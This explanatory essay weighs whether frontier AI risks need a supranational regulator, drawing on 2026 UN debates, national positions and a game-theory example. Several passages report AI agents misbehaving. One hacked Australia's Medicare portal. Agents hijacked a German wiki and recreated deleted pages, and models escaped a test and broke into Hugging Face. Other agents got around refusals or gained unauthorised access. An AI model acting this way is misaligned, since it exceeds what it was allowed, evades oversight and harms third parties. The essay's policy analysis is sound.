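# Whether AI risks need a supranational regulator, and how such a regulator's performance is judged

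## What a supranational AI regulator would be, and where the question stands in late 2026

Most rules that apply to artificial intelligence (AI) are national laws, which stop at the border. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, but people in nearly every country use those models or are affected by them. In 2026 this mismatch brought AI before the UN Security Council, and dozens of governments asked for common standards and some form of shared oversight. The US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, refused any arrangement that would place a regulator above it.

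Part of the disagreement is about what people mean by a regulator. A president who wants "international oversight" of AI may mean a committee of scientists that writes a yearly report, or inspectors with the right to enter a data centre. An argument for creating the committee is very little reason to give inspectors that right.

### What "supranational" means

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *Political Unification Revisited*, treated supranationality as a composite of three elements. A body can have one of them, or two, or all three:

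1. The people who make its significant decisions are not national representatives and take no instructions from governments. (Governments may still elect or appoint them.)
2. Its members have a legal duty to comply with those decisions.
3. It deals with private parties directly. A person or a firm can approach it, or owe it something, without a government standing in between.

The European Court of Human Rights has all three. Its judges sit as individuals, its judgments bind states, and a person who has exhausted the courts at home can take their own government before it. The UN Security Council has mostly only the second. Its resolutions can bind every UN member, but the diplomats who vote on them follow instructions from their governments, and five of the fifteen members hold a veto.

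A supranational regulator is a body above the state whose decisions bind states or firms even when a member government disagrees. "International body" is a wider term that covers any organisation states create, including the many that can only advise, convene or report. States create both kinds by delegating a defined power, such as inspecting or fining, to a body that uses it on their behalf.

Delegation comes in degrees, and it helps to set them out as a ladder.

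| Rung | What the body may do | What a state gives up | An existing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Assess evidence and publish findings | Nothing | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Common standards | Write rules for states to put into their own law | Little, until it adopts them | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision |
| Audit | Check how well a state's own regulator works | The ability to hide its failings | International Civil Aviation Organization |
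| Inspection | Send its own staff into plants and laboratories | Control over who enters | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Licensing | Permit or refuse an activity | The decision itself | International Seabed Authority, for deep-sea mining |
| Sanction | Punish those who break the rules | The freedom to ignore them | UN Security Council |

The ladder and Etzioni's elements measure different things. The Security Council is on the top rung but is barely supranational by Etzioni's first test. Chemical weapons inspectors are on a lower rung, yet they work as individuals and enter private sites as well as government ones. "Does AI need a global regulator?" is therefore at least six questions, and a government can answer yes to the second and no to the fifth without contradicting itself. Many governments seemed to be doing roughly that in 2026. The EU's AI Office already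 has binding powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in member states, but no body has such powers worldwide.

### Frontier AI and the three risks

The argument is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model stops counting as frontier AI once newer ones surpass it, even though it is as dangerous as before. Rules for frontier AI therefore need a cutoff, and the usual proposal is a capability threshold, meaning a level of model ability, or of computing power used in training, at which stricter duties begin.

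Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned the Security Council of two risks, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The first is misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm they could not have done without it; his example was terrorists making biological weapons. The second is loss of control, where a system acts in ways its developers did not intend and people cannot reliably stop it.

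Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of concentration of power as well as loss of control. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that he told the Council no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its view of the world on everyone else. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, considered this the biggest danger. He called it the "asymmetry" of powerful AI and recommended countering it with open-source models, which anyone can download.

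These three risks call for different regulators, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Licensing a few trusted laboratories might make misuse harder while giving those laboratories more power. Open models spread power more widely, including to people who want to misuse it.

Company chiefs who warn about their own products may gain from rules that suit them, so a little suspicion is fair. Delangue told the Council that "fear-based narratives" were a poor guide to decisions. But warnings also came from outside industry. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

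### What the United Nations already has

Bengio spoke as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The panel's role is limited to assessing evidence and reporting on it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres summed up its first report by saying that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities" (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). In September 2026 the panel published a brief on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the panel concluded that the incident offers no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control.

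The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all UN members, exists alongside the panel and first met in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Hearing from more countries is a real gain, but neither the Dialogue nor the panel can require anything of a state or a company.

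Attention to AI has grown at the UN. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI* that the count was 135 countries, up from about 50 in 2025. Both figures count only mentions. Leaders meant very different things by AI, and some raised it to reject international regulation.

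### Three calls in nine weeks

Norway and Finland acted first, on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is barely a page long and contains three demands, each addressed to a different party.

The first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, including testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. The second is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The third is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification (checking by inspection, measurement or records that a state or firm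 does what it has promised) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

This third demand is probably the closest that a large group of governments came in 2026 to asking for a regulator, but its wording is cautious. States are to "explore" the institution, which would "enable" verification, and that could mean inspecting or merely helping others inspect. A model crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting. The proposal is on the common-standards rung of the ladder, and perhaps partly on the audit or inspection rung. It does not mention licences or penalties.

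Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, from the European Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the eve of the Barbados summit in November, the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The original signatories came from every inhabited continent except South America, but they did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. None was the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so they were asking for oversight of companies that are mostly subject to another country's laws.

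Two days later, on 23 September, the Security Council discussed the subject. It had held discussions on AI in 2023, in 2024 and at an open debate in September 2025, but the Center on International Cooperation counts this as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, had to show that the topic fell within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

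The company chiefs asked for less than a regulator. According to dpa-AFX, Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with evaluation systems that keep up with the technology and common global standards for testing models. Altman wanted governments accountable to their people to shape standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the briefing, used stronger language, comparing the moment to the start of the atomic age, when, he said, the world also had to organise a new technology. Council members left the briefing divided over what to do.

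French President Emmanuel Macron then gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video on 9 November. Companies also signed the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whereas the Nordic text had no company signatories. Its preamble states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods.

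Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed the Paris Call at first, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on a shared limit to the risk a model may pose. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The complaint seems right as far as it goes, because nobody has the power to act if a signatory skips the outside testing.

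Two weeks later, Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that developers should have to agree to the principles to get access to markets. This would give the Paris Call some force without a new body, because each government would close its own market to developers who refuse.

The last of the three calls came from Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, where the UN and the Barbadian government held a special summit on AI safety on 23 November. Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" behind it, in the wording that HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* carries. He listed the contents:

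- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise put all this into practice

Gill had explained before the speech that the framework gives countries a structure for building their own safety infrastructure and is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, but did not want a single model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Radio Generation therefore overstated the speech by reporting it as a call for a global system to regulate AI. Guterres left open who would carry out the independent oversight, and over whom.

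The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes as a political appeal with no firm money behind it. Guterres nevertheless hopes for about three billion dollars in first pledges to a fund that would help poorer countries build AI capacity. A year is also very little time by UN standards. Shortly before the summit, the negotiators in Geneva's long-running talks on autonomous weapons gave themselves until 2028.

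At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, demanded that if an AI agent hacks a bank in her country, the laboratory that built it should pay. She also wants the terms of sale to include a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a model in an emergency. The switch would be a national power that requires the seller's agreement but no international body. A frontier developer might not agree to such terms for a market the size of Barbados.

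### The American refusal

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this to the Security Council the next day. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* shows Kratsios taking the same position in February, so their opposition was not only a reaction to the summer's incidents.

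Kratsios gave three reasons. First, he told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and he thought the UN should stick to spreading good practice so that states can build their own capacity. Second, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Third, he had argued in February that AI cannot deliver a better future under bureaucratic oversight and central control. Trump added a fourth reason, the race with China, which he believes the United States is winning "by a lot".

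The point about knowledge has some force, since few governments employ people who can test a frontier model. But that shortage also supports a supranational regulator. If understanding qualifies a regulator, a single well-staffed body looks better placed than nearly two hundred national ones, most of them without the staff. The point about accountability is harder to answer, because American voters can remove their legislators but not an international inspectorate. Mottley would presumably reply that Barbadians have no vote over American legislators.

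No text from the autumn proposes the "global regulator" that Kratsios said would not secure a prosperous future. Yeni Şafak's *US rejects globalist AI controls at UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". If his worry was where dialogue could lead, his position is consistent. An institution that starts by setting standards may gain stronger powers later, so a state that wants it to have none of those powers does best to refuse from the start.

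Domestically, the Trump administration relies largely on companies' promises. In September Trump hosted American technology executives, who signed an agreement on AI safety. HeadTopics calls it a voluntary code of conduct, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. This approach somewhat weakens Kratsios's appeal to other countries to trust in sovereign lawmaking, as does Trump's position that the United States needs no new AI-specific rules.

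The United States and China are, however, talking about AI. When Trump received Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their official texts match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "SI" (for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology) where the Chinese State Council writes "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on evaluating advanced models before release, on preserving human control and on a direct line for serious incidents. He did not say whether the line worked yet (VOA, 2026, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*).

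Much depends on details that neither government has published. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked who sits at each end and whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model or a market crash. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi, who met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and neither side announced a breakthrough.

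In the bilateral track, two states exchange information and each keeps all its powers, so neither is subject to a supranational authority. In an emergency between the two countries with the most advanced AI, this may well be more useful than a committee in New York, but it does nothing for countries outside the arrangement, such as Barbados.

### What China has said

Press summaries present China's position as the opposite of the United States'. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Chinese officials' statements are more favorable to international governance than American ones, but vaguer than these summaries suggest. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador,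 told the Security Council that regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation all needed continuous improvement, and that countries should give equal weight to development and security. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of the state news agency Xinhua.

A government could say all of this and still refuse to admit an inspector. China did not sign the Paris Call and was not among the Nordic call's signatories at launch. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence after Bridgetown that either Washington or Beijing had committed to Guterres's framework, and it cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recall that both had stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. The two powers openly disagree about the general idea of global governance, but they may be much closer than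 the speeches suggest on whether to give a specific power to a specific body.

### A framework without a sponsor

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and has said that he will urge his successor to make AI safety a priority. No successor had been chosen by early December. The Security Council must first recommend a candidate, and any of its five permanent members, which are divided over AI among other subjects, can block one. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that a tenth straw poll on 30 November again produced no winner.

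Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with eleven votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, a late entrant, had eight in favour and five against, including only one from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, who runs the UN's nuclear inspectorate and so knows more than most about international verification, had seven in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members. Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general may have to act as caretaker from 1 January while the Council keeps looking.

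## Which AI risks a state cannot manage alone

On joining the Paris Call in November 2026, the Canadian government released a statement that describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global", as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports. Spam is global too, and governments get by without a world inspectorate for it. A case for putting a regulator above the state has to meet three conditions:

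1. Harm crosses borders, so weak rules in one state endanger people in others.
2. Laxity pays. Each state gains by having weaker rules than the rest, even if all of them would prefer strict rules everywhere.
3. No lesser arrangement, such as national law or a treaty between a few states, removes that gain.

A risk that fails any of the three can stay with national governments or with some looser form of cooperation.

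Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue for the first two conditions. AI products, accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state's own rules may not protect even its own people. They also expect the geopolitical rewards of AI to discourage states from regulating enough, and note that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023. The argument is plausible but doesn't settle how large the effect is or when it would justify a new authority.

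### Five states with one shared risk

All the numbers in this example are invented. Five states each host one frontier developer. Without safeguards, each developer has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards, the chance is 0.2%. A catastrophe anywhere costs each of the five states 100 units, and safeguards cost the state that imposes them 5 units a year, mostly in slower progress. If the chances are independent and *k* states act, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is

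1 − 0.998^*k* × 0.98^(5 − *k*)

The table gives the risk and what each state can expect to lose per year, including the cost of safeguards for those that act.

| States that act | Yearly risk | Expected loss, state that acts | Expected loss, state that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 6.0 | – |
| 4 | 2.8% | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 12.9 | 7.9 |
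| 0 | 9.6% | – | 9.6 |

Suppose four of five states act and the fifth is deciding whether to. Acting would cut the risk from 2.8% to 1.0%, which would save the fifth state about 1.8 units but cost it 5, so it abstains. The other four states would each have saved about 1.8 units too, so the world forgoes a total benefit of about 8.9 units to avoid a cost of 5. The same happens at any cost between 1.8 and 8.9 units.

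The other four states face the same choice, and the result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by abstaining, however many of its neighbours act, so none acts and each loses 9.6 units a year. If all five acted, each would lose only 6.0.

Safeguards cost the last state 5 units but save it only 1.8, leaving a gap of 3.2 units. The last state would act if a fine, a lost export market or anything else made abstaining at least 3.2 units more expensive. (If no other state acts, the gap is about 3.3 units.) A supranational regulator is one way to close the gap, but there are others.

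### What the result depends on

The gap between 1.8 and 8.9 comes entirely from harm that crosses borders. If a catastrophe hurt only the state where it began, that state would still save 1.8 units by acting, but nobody else would save anything. The state would decide for itself whether acting was worthwhile, and outsiders would have no reason to interfere.

The cost of safeguards matters just as much. Below 1.8 units, every state acts on its own and no regulator is necessary. Both limits also rise with the damage. If a catastrophe did 1,000 units of damage to each state, the last state would save about 18 by acting, so it would willingly spend 5 on safeguards. This weakens the argument that the world needs a regulator because AI might kill everyone, since a worse catastrophe gives each government a stronger selfish reason to prevent it. Supporters of a regulator would probably reply that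 governments don't believe the warnings, or care mostly about the next few years. They may well be right, but then the first remedy is better evidence, which an advisory panel can supply.

A large state also has more reason to act alone than a small one. A state that would bear half of the world's 500 units of damage saves about 4.2 units by acting alone.

The example also assumes that a state gives up the same amount by adopting safeguards whatever the other states do. In a race, the amount changes as rivals adopt safeguards, and whether it rises or falls depends on why the states are racing. A state that mainly fears falling behind gives up little once its rivals have adopted safeguards too. If it gave up only 1 unit when everyone else acts, the last state would join willingly, and the five could keep an agreement without penalties as long as each could see that the others were complying.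 A state that wants to pull ahead gives up more, because its rivals' restraint is its best opportunity to do so. Verification would then expose cheating but would not remove the incentive to cheat.

Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* says Washington fears that binding limits would weaken American firms while China advances under a different system. The essay concludes that mistrust strengthens the case for internationally verified standards. That conclusion follows if Washington is motivated by fear, but much less so if it wants to stay ahead. Trump's remark that the United States is winning "by a lot" suggests some of both motives.

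When four of the five states act, the one that abstains accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk, but the four still achieve nearly 80% of the reduction that all five could. A partial agreement is well worth having in this example because the risks add up. Other risks depend on the weakest link. If one company publishes a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, care in the other four states achieves very little. In the extreme case, a single abstention brings back the full 9.6% risk. The last state would then save 8.6 units by acting, which is more than the cost of 5, so it would want to act. The trouble comes from a state that lacks the ability to act or does not believe in the danger, and training and money may help more there than fines.

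### What the 2026 incidents show

The clearest cross-border case of 2026 is the Medicare breach in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

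OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of its past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

For about the first eight of the twelve weeks between breach and notification, apparently nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI knew for the last four weeks before the Australian government was notified. The EU requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). A 15-day rule in Australia, counted from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by about two weeks, but it would not have helped anyone detect the breach sooner.

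Those eight weeks are probably the more serious problem. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It was searching about 50 petabytes of its own data for more such incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. No foreign government could do that search, because the records belong to the company.

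The damage, however, was small. The defence minister said the portal holds aggregated statistics on healthcare use, with no individual claims or medical histories (Jose and Thomas (2026), *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). He called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was a legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Kwon said the attack was "not super-sophisticated".

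Also in June, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, when a moderator noticed the traffic and began deleting it, backup pages appeared in response. On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests but does not prove that someone at the company had noticed. OpenAI later said it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question rather than a security one. No American law required the company to disclose the incident. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

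The July breach of Hugging Face was worse in technical terms, since OpenAI's models escaped a closed test and compromised the platform's infrastructure. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* describes Hugging Face as an American firm. If so, one American company's software broke into another American company, and American law could deal with it. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, criticised OpenAI for presenting the affair as a partnership and wrote that she would have thought "someone would go to prison or something" (The National (2026)). She was complaining about domestic enforcement, and a supranational regulator is no substitute for it.

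Other developers have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Anthropic found its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and that Google's Gemini broke into several systems by guessing login credentials. Some cases had mundane causes. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise by Irregular, an outside testing firm, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model attacked the real site. An international body that tested models itself would have to guard against such accidents.

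In these incidents, agents got around a refusal in pursuit of an ordinary task, and the developer failed to notice. A serious loss of control would probably involve both, but even a hundred minor intrusions would not establish whether the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2%, 0.2% or far lower. The Medicare and wiki cases are good evidence for one of the three conditions, that harm crosses borders, but poor evidence for another, that a state gains from lax rules. The United States had no disclosure law, but nothing in these incidents shows that it went without one to gain an advantage.

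### National law and market access

Australia responded first with national law. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory reporting by AI companies and a safety regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027 (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notifying was voluntary. Companies that accept the duty this readily probably find it a small burden. In the example's terms, reporting is below the 1.8-unit line, so states can require it without waiting for one another.

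It is less clear how large the gap in the law was. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not establish that no crime took place. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion.

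Australia has some leverage over OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. The company is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, and it flew in a senior executive to apologise. But Australian officials have no right to inspect a training run in California. The agent that broke in was an unreleased prototype, so a rule that applies only to models on sale in Australia would not have covered it. The government could instead require any company that sells models in Australia to meet standards for internal testing.

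Conditions of this kind work when the market is large enough. In the five-state example, the customers would have to threaten a loss of at least 3.2 units. The EU, whose rules already bind foreign firms that sell models in its member states, can probably make a threat that large, but Barbados cannot. The threat also doesn't work against a military laboratory or any developer that doesn't need foreign customers. Several EU ministers seem to think conditions on market access are not enough. On 1 December they called for stronger international cooperation on AI safety, and Hungary's minister urged the EU to initiate a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report.

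### Deals among a few states

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) observe in *Global AI governance* that very few places have the capacity to develop and regulate AI. An agreement between China, the EU and the United States may therefore be enough to deal with the key risks, and one between only China and the United States would be even simpler.

In the five-state example, if only two states act, each of them loses 11.3 units, more than the 9.6 it would lose if no state acted. If three act, each of them loses 9.5, so acting is barely worthwhile. But these results depend on the assumption that the five states are equal. If nearly all dangerous development took place in the United States and China, a deal between them would cover nearly all of the risk. The case for a two-power deal therefore depends on where the risk comes from, which could change within a few years.

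A small deal also needs no authority to punish cheats, at least in principle. Suppose all five states act, and each will stop if it catches another cheating. The cheat gains 3.2 units in the first year. Once the agreement collapses, it is 3.6 units worse off in every later year than under the agreement (9.6 instead of 6.0). If the others find out within a year, any government that looks two years ahead will see that it loses by cheating. If they need five years, cheating may look attractive. A deal among rivals can therefore probably survive without a body to punish cheats, but probably not without verification. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing only exchanges information and does not verify compliance.

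Another possibility is a club that controls chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes barring states without certified rules for frontier AI from importing the most advanced chips. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore impose a large loss on a state that stays out, very likely more than the equivalent of 3.2 units if that state has serious AI ambitions.

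The weakness of Belfield's club is that it has no leverage over its leading member, the United States, if Washington prefers lax rules. Export controls put pressure on states that need to buy chips, and the United States helps decide who may buy them. The controls can also damage the wider cooperation they are meant to support. Roberts and colleagues recall that a Chinese delegate told the Security Council's first AI meeting, in 2023, that American export controls undermined the prospects for global governance. The club also relies on an international agency to certify national rules, so it cannot replace one.

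Belfield's main assumption, which he states openly, is that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. If developers learn to make the same progress with much less, or to spread training across many sites, chip controls become much less useful.

### What open-weight models do to small deals

Any deal among a few states will work only for a limited time, because training AI models is getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs a billion dollars today will cost ten million in four years, and developers in far more than five states will be able to afford it.

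Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, further shorten the time before a capability spreads. Users need only the hardware to run the model, since its developer has already paid for the training. Most estimates put the best open models months rather than years behind the best closed ones. Suppose the lag is six months, and a few states agree to keep a dangerous capability inside closed models. If a developer outside the agreement then publishes an open model with the same capability, the agreement has delayed public access to it by six months.

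How much a six-month delay helps depends on the risk. For misuse, an open model that matches last winter's best closed model is as dangerous as that model was then, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied it. The delay still gives defenders time, which matters in cybersecurity. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI had cut the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Six months of early access to the strongest tools for finding flaws would be a real advantage, but building defences against a new pathogen could easily take longer than that.

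The danger of losing control of an AI system is presumably greatest with the newest and most capable systems, so an agreement among the states that host those systems covers the most dangerous ones, even when older models are free to download. The agreement remains useful as long as its members still host the most capable systems.

Open weights would be a problem even for a worldwide regulator. It would have to check models before their weights are published, and its members would have to include the states whose companies publish them. A regulator with strong powers over only three countries would do little better than a treaty among those three. Open weights therefore strengthen the case for broad membership and early testing, but they also make any such system harder to enforce.

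### A stronger network of existing bodies

Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing institutions than build a central one. They describe the present arrangements as a weak "regime complex", a set of partly linked bodies with overlapping tasks and nobody in charge. It includes the OECD, the G7, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and several standards organisations. They want these bodies to align their targets, share information, form partnerships and have a way to settle conflicts. An expert body would supply common goals. The OECD could do this for economic and social questions as a stopgap, ideally on a mandate from the more representative G20. Creating new institutions to fill gaps would be a second priority.

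Their case rests on two kinds of obstacle. The first is that states compete without a common authority, which makes them doubt one another's intentions. The second is that international institutions are in poor condition, with more members than at their founding, harder problems and overlapping mandates. Standards bodies overlap so much that companies can choose the forum they like best. A central agency would face both obstacles. It would also need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies, and its mandate could soon be out of date.

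The paper cites climate policy as a precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, governments gave up on a single central bargain and encouraged action at many levels, with scientific reports as the common reference. The paper acknowledges that AI is more contentious and competitive than climate, and that members of a loose network can shirk or break their promises, which is the problem in the five-state example.

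A network can still lower the cost of safeguards through shared tests and common methods. If the cost fell from 5 units to below 1.8, each state would adopt them on its own. Better evidence might also persuade governments that the damage would be greater than they thought. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November 2026 to strengthen cooperation between their AI bodies on testing and evaluation, which is roughly what Roberts and colleagues recommend. But if safeguards stay expensive because they slow the leading developers down, the network has no means of closing the gap between their cost and each state's own benefit.

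The record on voluntary commitments is discouraging. All 193 UNESCO members adopted the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but when Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the policy tools into practice. A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal that the OECD's 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States. A supranational regulator would face the same danger, since states can usually leave those too. She is more hopeful than Roberts and colleagues about new institutions, however, and points out that governments set up the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

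Roberts and colleagues think AI lacks the material bottlenecks that make nuclear controls possible, while Belfield thinks chips are a tighter bottleneck than uranium. They are mostly discussing different kinds of AI. Anyone can run a small hiring algorithm, so a central regulator for AI in general would be hopeless. Training a frontier model takes rare chips and a visible data centre, which an inspector could at least find. The objection to a central body is therefore much weaker for frontier AI, as long as training stays this expensive. One of Roberts and colleagues' premises is also outdated. In 2024 they doubted that a UN expert body was viable, but the General Assembly created one the following year.

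### Sorting the risks

The three conditions divide AI risks quite differently from a ranking by seriousness.

| Risk | Does harm cross borders? | Does laxity pay? | Would something less do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring, lending or policing | Mostly no | Little | Yes, national law |
| Unsafe consumer products and medical devices | Through imports, which a state can refuse | Somewhat | Yes, national regulators with shared standards |
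| Job losses and inequality | Partly, through trade | Somewhat | Mostly, though taxation may need a treaty |
| Minor intrusions by AI agents | Yes | A little | Probably, matching laws on testing and reporting |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Yes | Yes, and one lax state may be enough | Doubtful |
| Loss of control of a frontier system | Yes | Yes, if safeguards slow developers down | Perhaps, a verified deal among the host states |

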